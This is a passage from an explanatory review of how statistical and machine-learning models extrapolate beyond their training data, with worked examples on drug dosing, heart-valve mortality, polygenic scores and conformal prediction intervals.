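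Nearest neighbours also become less informative as the number of covariates grows. Suppose there are 1,000 training people, all covariates are independent and normal, and a new person is average on every covariate. With two covariates, the nearest training person is about 0.04 standard deviations away and a typical one 1.2. With 1,000 covariates, the nearest is almost as far away as a typical one, at about 29 compared with 32. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same pattern for several kinds of distribution, including heavy-tailed ones. However, *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that what matters is whether distances reflect real differences, and that a person's nearest neighbours can still be the right ones when noise makes up most of the distance.

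An autoencoder is a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Its reconstruction error can serve as a distance:

score = squared difference between the input and its reconstruction

According to *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), the method relies on the premise that a network trained only on normal data reconstructs normal inputs better than abnormal ones. This premise can fail. Suppose a linear autoencoder compresses standardised age and BMI, which are positively correlated, into one number. The best single number is their sum, and the autoencoder reconstructs each covariate as half that sum. An old person with average BMI, at (2, 0), is reconstructed as (1, 1), with a score of 2. An old person with low BMI, at (2, −2), is reconstructed as (0, 0), with a score of 8. An old person with high BMI, at (2, 2), is reconstructed exactly, with a score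 of zero, and so would be someone at (20, 20).

Nonlinear autoencoders can have the same fault. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) describes networks that reconstruct points far outside the training data so well that obvious anomalies go undetected. It recommends checking for this before relying on the score.

### Variance: errors in the estimated coefficients

For linear regression, the link between distance and error follows from a short calculation. With one covariate z, in standard deviations from its average, the model is

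predicted dose = average dose + slope × z

Suppose the doses of n training people scatter around the true line with standard deviation σ. The estimated average then has a variance of σ²/n and the estimated slope a variance of σ²/(n − 1). These two errors are uncorrelated, and an error in the slope changes the prediction by z times as much. The variance of the prediction is therefore σ²/n + z² × σ²/(n − 1). With several covariates, D² takes the place of z²:

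variance of prediction = σ² × [ 1/n + D² / (n − 1) ]

The part in brackets is the leverage, a standard measure of how strongly a person's outcome can influence the fit, given that person's covariates. Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, derive its relation to Mahalanobis distance. They also describe using the highest leverage in the training data as a cutoff, above which a prediction is an extrapolation.

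If doses scatter by 20 mg, the standard error of the prediction is as follows.

| Distance D | 100 training people | 10,000 training people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 mg | 0.2 mg |
| 2.31 | 5.1 mg | 0.5 mg |
| 4.0 | 8.3 mg | 0.8 mg |

The old, light person has the largest error because age and BMI usually rise together in the training data. These data determine the combined effect of high age and high BMI fairly well, but not the difference between the two effects. The prediction for an old, light person depends on that difference.

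Training on a hundred times as many people makes the standard error about ten times smaller at every distance. In a large hospital dataset, variance alone would therefore rarely explain a big error in older patients, at least for a model with few coefficients.

### Bias: the wrong curve

More data does not correct a wrong functional form. Let x be age in standard deviations from its average, normally distributed in training, and suppose the true outcome is

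y = x + 0.1x²

With enough data, a fitted straight line approaches y = x + 0.1, because x² averages 1 and is uncorrelated with x. Its error is 0.1 × (x² − 1).

| Standard deviations above average age | True outcome | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

A larger sample does not remove these errors. If outcomes scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the line's prediction at x = 4 is 0.41 with 100 people and 0.04 with 10,000, but the bias is 1.5 in both cases.

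A larger sample can still help researchers notice the curve. With 100 people, the estimated coefficient of x² has a standard error of about 0.07, so a true value of 0.1 could easily be mistaken for chance. With 10,000 people, the standard error is 0.007 and the curve is unmistakable. Adding the x² term removes the bias but increases the variance. At x = 4, the standard error of the prediction rises to 1.14 with 100 people and 0.11 with 10,000. Adding the term therefore improves accuracy there only slightly in the small sample, but greatly in the large one.

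Bartley and colleagues illustrate this kind of bias with measurements from American lakes. On logarithmic scales, chlorophyll rises nearly linearly with phosphorus in the middle of the range, but this linear relationship does not hold in lakes with extremely low or high phosphorus.

### What common models do beyond their data

Flexible models can fit a curve within the training range, so their errors beyond it depend on how each type of model extrapolates. In the earlier example, the right dose in mg/kg is 2.2 − 0.0002 × age², and training covers ages 20 to 60. Suppose each flexible model fits this curve almost perfectly within that range.

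| Age | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose | 1.48 | 1.22 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Tree ensemble | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Network with rectified linear units | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Gaussian process | 1.48 | 1.72 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| Straight line | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.21 | 1.05 |

A decision tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 58, and predicts the average outcome of the people in the training data with the same answers. If the training data ends at age 60, the tree predicts the average dose for ages 58 to 60 for everyone over 58, however old they are. An ensemble combines many trees, and its predictions also stay constant beyond the range of the training data. In *TabularMath*, where nearly every held-out answer was larger than any in training, four tree ensembles gave the exact answer in at most 0.2% of cases.

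A rectified linear unit outputs its input when the input is positive, and zero otherwise. The graph of a network of such units is made of straight pieces, and the last piece continues indefinitely. In the example, it keeps the curve's slope at 60, which is −0.024 mg/kg a year. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved for a simplified kind of two-layer network that predictions approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In their experiments, this happened almost immediately beyond the training data. They also proved that such networks learn a linear relation correctly everywhere if the training data extend in all directions from the origin. This guarantee does not apply if, for instance, one input has the same value for everyone in training.

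The predictions of some networks level off outside the range of the training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the curve x² between −3 and 3. A network of sigmoid units, whose output has an upper and a lower limit, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the true value at x = 6 is 36. They also cite work by Kang and colleagues on networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers. As inputs became more unusual, those networks' predictions tended towards a constant close to the best single guess for the training data.

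A Gaussian process predicts a person's outcome from the outcomes of similar people, using a function called a kernel to set how strongly two people's outcomes are correlated. A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between the two people's inputs. In the table, the correlation falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 10 years, and the prior prediction, made before any data are used, is 1.85 mg/kg at all ages, the average dose in training. Beyond 60, the data have less influence, so the prediction climbs back towards 1.85 and the 80-year-old would get nearly twice the right dose. Ambrogioni (2023), in *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes*, shows that this return to the prior prediction occurs with all the usual stationary kernels that are not periodic, and proposes kernels that avoid it. He objects to the return because a student with very high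 grades in primary school is more likely to do well at college than to fall back to the population average.

Some models mix these behaviours. The trees in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) predict an average near the training data and gradually switch to a Gaussian process further away.

The network does best in this example because the true curve bends only slightly after 60. If the right dose stopped falling at 60, the tree ensemble would be off by 0.02 mg/kg at age 80 and the network by 0.48. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, found a similar reversal in the ranking of models in physics. They trained models on one side of a transition, such as the temperature at which a metal becomes magnetic, and tested them on the other side. An ordinary neural network had larger errors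 than polynomials and kernel methods in four of five cases. For the magnet, its typical error was 29% of the outcome's standard deviation, compared with 6% to 8% for the others. But the network had the smallest error for a heated layer of fluid, because its output levelled off and the true temperatures changed little in the test region.

### The assumption behind a distance bound

Without some assumption, no distance limits the error, since an outcome can follow one curve exactly up to age 60 and take any value after that. The most common assumption is that the outcome and the prediction both change at a limited rate. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. Suppose this holds for the true outcome with constant L1 and for the model with constant L2. If the nearest training person is at distance d,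 then

error ≤ error at the nearest training person + (L1 + L2) × d

The bound adds the two constants because the outcome could rise while the prediction falls. This makes the bound very loose. In the dose example, the right dose changes by at most 0.032 mg/kg a year up to age 80, and the network's prediction by at most 0.024 mg/kg. The bound for an 80-year-old is 20 × 0.056 = 1.12 mg/kg, which is more than the right dose, while the actual error is 0.08 mg/kg.

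Stronger assumptions give tighter limits. *Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) describes work by Pfister and Bühlmann that uses how the outcome changes within the data to limit how it can change beyond the data. Between ages 20 and 60, the right dose falls by 0.008 to 0.024 mg/kg a year. If it kept falling at a rate in that range, the right dose at 80 would be between 1.00 and 1.32 mg/kg, which excludes the true value of 0.92. Assuming instead that the slope keeps *changing* at the same rate gives exactly 0.92. The data up to 60 fit both assumptions, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the drug.

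For polynomials, Wei and colleagues calculate how much the error can grow using only the locations of the training and test regions, without test outcomes. Suppose the training data are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the true relationship and the model are both straight lines. The squared error at x is then at most 1 + 3x² times the average squared error in training, which is 13 times at x = 2 and 49 times at x = 4. For quadratic curves, the limits at the same points are 164 and 2,810 times. A more flexible formula can fit more shapes, but its small errors within the training range can grow much faster outside it.

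Similar bounds for whole groups add the model's error on the training population to a term for the distance between the two populations. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, point out that such a bound is of little use for a large shift, because the distance term remains even if the model has no error on the training population. In their tests, which included fluid flow, errors far from the training data kept falling as the training set grew. They prove that this can happen for very smooth functions, and that a model can extrapolate further in inputs that have less influence on the outcome.

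### When distance and error come apart

Irrelevant covariates can hide a relevant difference. Among people from the training population, the average D² equals the number of covariates. If age is the only covariate, someone whose age is four standard deviations above average has a D² of 16, compared with an average of 1. With 99 other independent covariates, the same person has a D² of about 115, compared with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 14, and no longer stands out. An extreme value of an irrelevant covariate can also make a person look distant when the model's prediction is fine. In linear regression, however, irrelevant covariates do increase the variance of predictions, because the model has to estimate a coefficient for each one, with some error.

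A biological threshold can make the error jump. Suppose the right dose is 1.48 mg/kg from age 60 to 65, then drops to 1.00 mg/kg because an organ stops clearing the drug properly. A tree ensemble trained on patients aged up to 60 is nearly correct at 64, about 0.5 mg/kg too high at 66, and no worse at 90. The right dose has no Lipschitz constant as a function of age, because it jumps at 65. A formula can also have a turning point beyond the data that the biology doesn't have, as the James formula for lean mass does.

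A correct formula, however, has no bias that grows with distance. A model that has learned the BMI formula is as accurate at 200 kg as at 70 kg. *TabularMath* includes a program that searches for such formulas. On the held-out rows with the largest answers, the program was exactly right in 76.5% of cases when every main input was within its training range, and in 69.8% when at least one was outside it. TabPFN v2.5, a neural network for tables, instead followed the general trend. Giving it sixteen times as many rows raised its share of exact answers by 22.5 percentage points on a random split but by only 0.4 points on the largest answers, as expected if its errors there came from bias.

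Rocha and colleagues give an example in which distance is a misleading sign of uncertainty. In a test with a wave whose frequency changes with distance from a centre, the training data and the exact rule together determined the answer to 56.3% of the distant test questions, yet distance-based measures rated those questions the most uncertain.

### A large error just outside the training range

In *Why Directly Learning Periodic Trajectories Can Fail*, Zheng and Layton (2026) studied networks that receive the parameters of a repeating process, such as a biological clock, and predict its whole course over a fixed period. They prove that the networks' error can be large immediately beyond the training data, even when the underlying system changes smoothly.

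Suppose the training data include clocks with cycles of up to 25 hours, and a new clock has a cycle of 25.5 hours, only 2% longer. Over 1,000 hours, a 25-hour clock completes 40 cycles and the new clock completes 39.2, so if they start together, they end 0.8 of a cycle apart. A network whose output changes slowly with the parameters predicts nearly the same curve for both, so its prediction for the new clock is badly out of phase.

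Let W be the length of the recording and z the number of cycles by which the new clock and the nearest clock at the edge of the training range drift apart:

z = W × (difference in frequency)

For long recordings, and for new clocks close enough to the edge of the training range,

average squared error / variance of the curve over one cycle ≥ min(z², 1) − a small remainder

A model with a ratio of 1 does no better than predicting the curve's average at all times. In the example, z is 0.78, so the squared error is at least about 61% of the variance. Over 100 hours, z would be 0.078 and the lower bound would be less than 1% of the variance. The theorem assumes that the network is accurate at the edge of the training range and that its sensitivity to the parameters grows more slowly than W.

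The Lipschitz bound still holds here. Late in a long recording, a small change in the clock's frequency greatly changes its position, so the Lipschitz constant is very large and the bound allows a large error even at a tiny distance.

Zheng and Layton tested the idea on two simulated biological clocks, training on shorter cycles and testing on longer ones. With recordings as long as the longest training cycle, the average squared error was 0.228 for one clock and 0.200 for the other, on a scale where the training data have a variance of 1. The errors fell to 0.010 and 0.016 when the networks learned the shape of a single cycle, with every cycle stretched to the same length. A second network can predict the cycle length, but its small errors add up over time. When Zheng and Layton combined the predicted shape and length for the first clock, the error on longer cycles was 0.036 over one cycle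 and 0.60 over five.

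## Does measured error follow distance, for groups and for individuals?

Average error usually rises with distance from the training population, as researchers have found in heart patients, simulated pendulums and genetic predictions. But distance poorly predicts the size of the error for a single person. Both statements can be true of the same data, which partly explains why geneticists have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about distance.

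### Deaths after heart-valve implantation

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, predicted whether patients would die within 30 days of a minimally invasive aortic valve replacement. They used the records of 10,693 patients, with an average age of 79, from five Dutch hospitals. They held out each hospital in turn, trained a logistic regression on 80% of the patients at the other four, and kept the remaining 20% for an internal test.

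Each patient's distance was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on data from the four development hospitals. The researchers sorted the held-out hospital's patients into tenths by this distance and calculated the Brier score of each tenth. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient died and 0 if the patient survived. For a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, the squared difference is 0.01 if the patient survives and 0.81 if the patient dies.

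The score got worse with distance at all five hospitals, most clearly at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4. At Hospital 4, it worsened gradually over the first nine tenths and then sharply in the last tenth.

That sharp rise is based on few deaths. A tenth of Hospital 4's patients is about 200 people, of whom about 8 would die at the hospital's average rate of 3.9%. The number of deaths would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.7, and each extra death adds nearly 0.005 to that tenth's score. Chance alone therefore moves a typical score of 0.037 by about a third in either direction. A rise at all five hospitals is much harder to explain by chance than the jump at Hospital 4.

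Azizmalayeri and colleagues also reweighted the patients of each held-out hospital to resemble the development patients. Before this matching, the model did worse at Hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5 than in its internal test. Matching shrank or removed the gap at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so they attribute the gap at those hospitals to differences in the patients. The gap remained at Hospital 5, where they suggest that patient characteristics may relate differently to death. They base this on mortality, which was 2.7% at Hospital 5 and 3.4% at the other four, and which matching raised only to 2.8%. But fewer deaths normally improve the Brier score by lowering it, so lower mortality does not by itself explain why the model did worse at Hospital 5.

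### Higher mortality raises the Brier score of any model

Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that if a patient's true risk is q, even a perfect prediction has an expected Brier score of q − q². A prediction that is wrong by e adds e² to that score. In Hoessly's example, raising the true risk from 10% to 20% adds 0.07 to the expected score of a perfect prediction, whereas misjudging the risk by 10 percentage points adds 0.01.

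At the lower risks in the heart-valve study, the imbalance is greater.

| True risk of death | Score of perfect predictions | Added if every prediction is 3 points off |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| 6% | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| 12% | 0.106 | 0.001 |

Patients with unusual records may well be sicker than average. If mortality were 3% in the nearest tenth and 6% in the furthest, the score would almost double even if the predictions were equally good. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not report mortality for each tenth, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise comes from differences in mortality.

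The matched comparison has the same weakness. Mortality was 3.9% at Hospital 4 and about 3.1% at the other four. A model that gave every patient the average risk at their hospital would score 0.037 at Hospital 4 and 0.030 at the others. Matching may have closed the gap partly by giving less weight to high-risk patients.

There is some evidence that mortality is not the whole explanation, because AUC also differed between patients close to the development data and patients far from it. AUC does not depend directly on the death rate, although it does depend on how much risk varies within each group. A more direct check would compare each tenth's Brier score with the score from predicting that tenth's own death rate for everyone in it. This reference score is 0.074 for a tenth with 8% mortality, so a Brier score of 0.070 there would be slightly better than the reference, even though it is more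 than twice the score of a typical tenth with 3% mortality. Comparing the average predicted risk with the death rate in each tenth would show whether the model underestimates the risk of unusual patients.

### A pendulum without random variation

Chance contributes to every error in a medical test, but a simulation can leave it out. Alongside their propofol study, Meir and colleagues ran a second experiment on a simulated heavy cylinder that swings about one end while a constant torque, or twisting force, pushes it to one side. Their 5,000 training examples had torques from 10 to 12 newton metres, in steps of 0.5.

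They compared the same three types of model as for propofol: physics-only, learned and hybrid. The physical equations describe a simpler pendulum with all its mass at one point, and a separate network estimates the mass and length from the observed motion.

In the test, each of 5,000 new pendulums first swung for 10 seconds at a torque of 10. The torque then changed to a value between 6 and 11, and the models predicted the next 10 seconds. At 10 and 11, which are within the training range, the learned model and the hybrid had similar average errors. From 9 down to 6, the learned model's error grew more than the hybrid's. In a separate test at torques from 12.5 to 13.5, above the training range, all three models had larger errors than within it. The hybrid had the smallest errors and the physics-only model had the largest.

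The physics-only model's errors must come from the network's estimates of mass and length, not from the form of the equations. Meir and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's incomplete physics, but a rigid pendulum moves exactly like a point mass at a suitable distance from the pivot. For example, a cylinder with a mass of 3.75 kg, a length of 4.25 m and a radius of 2.25 m moves under any torque like a mass of 2.32 kg at 3.43 m. With these two numbers, the physics-only model would have no error at any distance from the training data.

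The out-of-range torques do not produce extreme motion either. For this cylinder, lowering the torque from 10 to 6 moves the resting position only from 7.3 to 4.4 degrees. The equations are the same at every torque, but the learned model lost accuracy because it had not learned how torque enters them. The experiment is clean evidence that average error can grow with distance from the training range. But all pendulums at a given torque are equally far from that range, so the experiment cannot show whether distance would identify the individual pendulums with the largest errors.

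### How a polygenic score predicts a trait

Genetics offers data on individuals, and in large numbers. A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as height, from a person's DNA. People carry different variants at many positions in the genome, and a genome-wide association study estimates how strongly each variant goes with higher or lower values of the trait. The score adds up these estimates:

score = sum over variants of (estimated effect × number of copies)

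A person has zero, one or two copies of each variant. If three variants have estimated effects of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 cm, someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third has a score of 0.4 cm.

Many variants in a polygenic score predict the trait only because people tend to inherit them together with a nearby variant that influences it. The strength of this link differs between populations, and variants that are common in the training population may be rare elsewhere. Saunders, Vrieze and Liu (2026), in *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, estimate that these two differences account for 56% to 84% of the average loss of accuracy when scores developed in people of European ancestry are used to predict smoking and drinking in people of other ancestries.

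Researchers measure genetic distance by first reducing each genome to a few coordinates, called principal components, that capture the main patterns of genetic variation. They then calculate how far each person's coordinates are from the training population's average, which puts everyone on one continuous scale.

### Accuracy according to the model itself

Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 people whom UK Biobank labels as white British, then tested the scores on 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. The correlation between genetic distance and individual accuracy averaged −0.95 across the traits and ranged from −0.71 to −0.97.

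Accuracy here is not a comparison of predictions with measured traits. Ding and colleagues calculated it for each person as

accuracy = 1 − (variance of the person's genetic value that remains after training) / (variance of genetic values)

A person's genetic value is the part of the trait that their variants determine. The posterior variance, which is the variance that remains after training, measures the model's uncertainty about that value. The researchers used one fixed denominator per trait to calculate accuracy, so differences in accuracy between people come entirely from the model's uncertainty.

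A strong correlation with distance therefore follows largely from how accuracy is calculated. In the simplest version of the model, where every variant has a small effect, Ding and colleagues show that the uncertainty term contains the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training data, as the variance of a linear regression's predictions does. The calculation also assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone, and they describe the result as an upper limit on true accuracy. For example, it overstates accuracy for counts of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in African Americans. One variant strongly affects their counts but is rare in the British training data, so the score leaves it out.

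Ding and colleagues compared predictions with measured height. They divided the patients into 20 groups by distance and calculated the squared correlation between score and height within each group. The correlation between these values and distance was −0.92. The strong result for height therefore does not depend on using the model's own estimate of accuracy, but this check measures accuracy only for groups.

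### Accuracy according to measured traits

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, trained polygenic scores for 15 traits on 336,923 UK Biobank participants and tested them on 69,500 others. They calculated each person's error as the squared difference between the predicted and measured trait, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and sex. For height, even a flexible curve fitted to genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in squared error.

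They also calculated a group measure, the share of variation in the trait that the score explains (R²), in 250 groups of 278 people. For height, R² fell almost steadily with distance, in agreement with Ding and colleagues. But accuracy for weight and body fat was highest at intermediate distances, and R² for white blood cell count dropped almost to zero a short distance from the training population.

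The white-cell result genuinely disagrees with the model-based calculation, which cannot detect a change in a variant's effect. Wang and colleagues re-estimated the variants' effects in test participants who were genetically fairly close to the training population. For lymphocytes, another type of white blood cell, 31.7% of the effects changed sign, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a type of blood fat. They suggest that natural selection on the immune system has differed between places and periods, so genetic associations from one population carry over poorly to others.

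The choice of performance measure can also reverse a trend. For white blood cell count, R² was near zero far from the training population, but individual errors were smaller there than close to it. For type 2 diabetes, the share of predicted cases who had the disease stayed roughly constant at medium and large distances, while the share of actual cases that the polygenic score identified increased. One possible reason is that the cutoff for predicting a case came from the training population. Ding and colleagues found that polygenic scores themselves tend to rise or fall with distance, so a fixed cutoff can select more people in one population than in another.

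The source of the accuracy figures explains part of the disagreement, mainly for traits whose genetic effects differ between populations. It explains little for height. There, measured traits give a correlation of −0.92 for groups, but distance explains 0.51% of the variation for individuals, and this difference comes mostly from averaging.

### How averaging produces a near-perfect correlation

Suppose height has a variance of 50 cm² after adjustment for sex and age. A polygenic score explains 30% of this variance in people closest to the training population and 2% in those furthest from it, and the share falls evenly in between. The average squared error is the variance that the score does not explain, so it rises from 35 to 49 cm². R², the share explained, falls by more than nine-tenths, but the typical error, the square root of the average squared error, grows only from 5.9 to 7.0 cm.

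Suppose also that individual errors follow a normal distribution around zero. A person's squared error then varies widely around its expected value, because some predictions happen to be nearly right and others are 15 cm off. Wang and colleagues' test included 69,500 people. The table shows how strongly squared error would correlate with distance in a test of that size, depending on how many people are in each average.

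| Number of groups | People per group | Correlation with distance | Variation explained by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13,900 | 0.99 | 98% |
| 20 | 3,475 | 0.97 | 94% |
| 250 | 278 | 0.75 | 56% |
| No grouping | 1 | 0.07 | 0.5% |

The people, predictions and errors are the same in every row. Averaging over thousands of people removes nearly all the individual variation and leaves the small, steady rise in error with distance. A correlation of 0.97 across groups therefore shows that the rise is regular but doesn't measure its size.

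Individual squared errors can also make distance look like a worse predictor than it is. In this example, distance determines each person's *expected* squared error exactly, and no other information could improve on it, yet it explains only 0.5% of the variation in actual squared errors. With normal errors, knowing everyone's expected squared error could never explain more than a third of that variation. Suppose half of the people have a typical error of 2 cm and the other half 6 cm. Knowing which half each person belongs to would be very useful, but it would explain only 16% of the variation in squared errors.

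Economists encountered the same problem with forecasts of volatility, which is how strongly prices fluctuate. The forecasts did badly when researchers compared them with later price changes. In *Answering the Skeptics*, Andersen and Bollerslev (1998) showed that the forecasts were accurate for the underlying volatility, and proposed measuring it better by using price changes within each day. Geneticists can't improve their measurements of height in a similar way, because each adult has only one height.

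The figure of 0.51% is thus weak evidence that distance fails to predict expected error. Comparing two people directly is more informative. In the example, a person at the far end has a larger error than a person at the near end in only 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. The expected errors at the two ends are too similar for distance to matter much to an individual.

Wang and colleagues also compared genetic distance with the Townsend index, a measure of deprivation in the area where a person lives. The index explained between 0.02% and 0.53% of the variation in squared error, depending on the trait, and for most traits it explained more than genetic distance did. Individual noise limits both predictors equally, so this comparison is better evidence against relying on distance alone than the low percentage of variation that distance explains. Errors for most traits were larger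 in more deprived areas, so a person can be genetically close to the training population and still belong to a group with larger errors.

### Weak scores give weak correlations

Saunders and colleagues tested genetic scores for five smoking and drinking traits against the reported behaviour of 217,812 Americans. They calculated separate scores from studies of people with European, African, American and East Asian ancestry, measured each person's genetic distance from the score's source population, and divided people into 20 groups by that distance. For whether someone had ever smoked regularly, the correlation between distance and R² ranged from −0.96 for the European source to −0.33 for the African source. For the other four traits, the correlations for the European source were between −0.77 and −0.94.

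The decline also appeared within one broad ancestry group. Among Americans of European ancestry, the European smoking score explained 12.7% of the variation in the tenth of people closest to the source population and 8.7% in the tenth furthest from it.

The correlation of −0.33 does not mean that the African score transfers better. The European source study of smoking had about 2.7 million participants, roughly 22 times as many as the African one, and a smaller study produces a less accurate score. If a score explains little variation even close to its source, random error can hide the decline in accuracy with distance. Suppose two scores each lose half of their R² between the nearest and the furthest of 20 groups of 10,500 people. If R² falls from 12% to 6%, random error in each group is about 0.5 percentage points and the correlation with distance is about −0.96. If it falls from 0.6% to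 0.3%, random error is about 0.13 points, nearly half of the decline, and the correlation is about −0.57.

### Refusing predictions for distant people

Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend that a hospital withhold the model's prediction for patients who are very different from the development data. This rule works well if average error jumps beyond some distance, as it seems to in the last tenth at Hospital 4, but much less well if error rises slowly and varies greatly between people at the same distance.

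In the height example, refusing the furthest tenth would still let through most of the bad predictions, and would reduce the average squared error from 42 to 41.3 cm², or by less than 2%. About 53% of the refused predictions would have been within 5 cm of the true height, compared with 60% in the nearest tenth.

Distance was more useful in a study of soil fungi. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (Young, Van Nuland and colleagues, 2026) predicted the number of fungal species in about 12,000 soil samples from satellite data. The tenth of samples furthest from the training data accounted for 16.5% of the total absolute error, 1.65 times its expected share. Flagging the samples with the fewest others nearby worked about equally well, at 1.67 times. But the tenth with the largest errors accounted for 39.7% of the total. Declining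 to predict for the most distant tenth would therefore lower the average error by about 7%, compared with 33% for a rule that always identified the worst predictions.

Whether refusing to predict helps also depends on what replaces the prediction. In the height example, the alternative is to predict the average height for everyone, which has an average squared error of 50 cm². The polygenic score has a slightly smaller error, 49 cm², even for the most distant people, so refusing to use it would gain nothing. For a heart patient, the alternative is a doctor's estimate of the risk, which may also be less accurate for unusual patients. A hospital would need to compare the two on distant patients before setting a limit.

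A limit based on the Brier score could also withhold predictions from the highest-risk patients, even if those predictions were correct. This would happen if the most distant patients had a high score mainly because more of them die. At Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, a limit set at the distance that includes 90% of the development patients would exclude a substantial share of patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend adapting the model for such hospitals, because refusal would leave too many patients without a prediction.

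## Do a model's uncertainty estimates warn that it has left its training population?

A model's uncertainty estimates often don't warn that it has left its training population. Many models give an interval around each prediction, but intervals that are reliable on a random split can be far too narrow in a held-out group. A hospital that withholds predictions with wide intervals could therefore miss unreliable ones. Some methods give no interval when they have no data on similar people, but after a hard split that can exclude almost everyone.

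A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true outcome with a stated probability, for example a dose between 102 and 138 mg with 80% probability. Coverage is the share of people whose true outcome falls inside their interval.

### How conformal prediction sets the width

Conformal prediction puts intervals with guaranteed coverage around any model's predictions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a general recipe that could be applied to the dosing model.

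1. Train the model and then leave it unchanged.
2. Take nine new patients whose right doses are known, called the calibration set, and calculate the model's error for each. Suppose the errors, in order of size, are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14, 18 and 30 mg.
3. For 80% coverage, multiply 0.8 by the number of calibration patients plus one, and round up if necessary. This gives 8, so take the eighth smallest error, 18 mg.
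4. Add and subtract 18 mg from every new prediction. A patient with a predicted dose of 120 mg gets the interval from 102 to 138 mg.

If the new patient comes from the same population, the model's error for that patient is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. In eight of the ten cases, the error is no larger than 18 mg. The same reasoning holds for any model, so even a bad model has the right coverage, but its intervals are wider.

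A 90% interval would use the ninth error, 30 mg. A 95% interval would need a tenth error, which doesn't exist, so the method returns an infinite interval. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration patients.

The guarantee requires exchangeability: the calibration patients and the new patient can swap places without changing the probabilities. Repeated records can violate this even when the population hasn't shifted. Lawal and colleagues tested this on jet engine records. When the same engines supplied both training and calibration records, coverage on new engines fell by up to 6 percentage points, because the model made smaller errors on engines it had trained on.

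The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration people, the true coverage of a 90% interval is typically between 88% and 92%. The doubly shifted group in the hospital with 500 records has only 52 people, and the same formula would give a range of about 82% to 97% for a calibration set of that size.

### Good average coverage can hide a group

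Conformal prediction guarantees coverage for the population as a whole. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the intervals always contain the outcome in the larger group and never in the smaller one, overall coverage is exactly 90%.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) describes a less extreme case in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Coverage was too high for the majority, whose outcomes were easy to predict, and too low for high-risk patients, and the two errors cancelled out in the average. The paper's corrections restored the intended coverage in every high-risk subgroup except the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration patients, and some combinations of risk factors that were both extremely rare and prone to large errors. A group shifted in both age and body mass index can easily be such a combination.

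A simple correction is to calibrate each group separately. But Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* that this can require sensitive information about patients, and that protecting the hardest group can make the prediction sets larger for everyone.

Coverage can stay at the intended level in older people without such corrections if the calibration data include them. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) reported coverage of at least the intended 90% in every subgroup examined, although the model's AUC was slightly lower at 60 and over (0.883) than under 60 (0.908). The researchers split their main cohort at random, so the result doesn't show what coverage would be in an age group left out of training and calibration.

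### Why a hard split breaks the guarantee

After a hard split at 60, a 70-year-old is not exchangeable with the calibration patients, who are all 60 or younger. In the earlier example, the right dose follows a curve and researchers fit a straight line to ages 20 to 60. If individual doses scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 mg/kg, calibration on these patients gives a 90% interval of about ±0.17 mg/kg.

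| Age | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the line (mg/kg) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Half-width of the interval (mg/kg) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Coverage | 86% | 56% | 11% | 0.1% |

The interval is equally wide at every age, so a doctor could not use its width to tell a reliable prediction from a useless one. More calibration patients would not help if they were all 60 or younger.

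### Weighting requires similar people in the calibration data

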